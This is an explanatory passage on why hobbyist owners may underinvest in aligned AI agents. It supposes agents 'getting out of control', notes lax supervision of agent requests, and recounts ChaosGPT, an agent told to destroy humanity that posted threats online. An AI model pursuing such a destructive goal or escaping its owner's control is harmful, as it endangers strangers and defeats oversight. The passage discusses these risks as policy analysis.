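That reason is weak if the method costs anything, because hobbyists bear little of the possible harm. Suppose a hobbyist's agent has a 1% chance each year of getting out of control, which would cost its owner $2,000 and strangers $1 million. On average, the owner would lose $20 a year and strangers $10,000. An aligned model that cost an extra $50 a year to run would be well worth it to society but not to the owner. Owners also may not supervise their agents closely. Mozilla reports that users approve AI agents' requests by default up to 93% of the time.

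A few people will want a dangerous AI. In April 2023 an anonymous user set up an agent called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. It searched the web and posted threats on Twitter but achieved nothing, because its model was far too weak. Because the user intended harm, a method that made AI follow its user's intentions more reliably would have made a stronger version of ChaosGPT more dangerous, unless the model refused the goal and the user could not remove the refusal.
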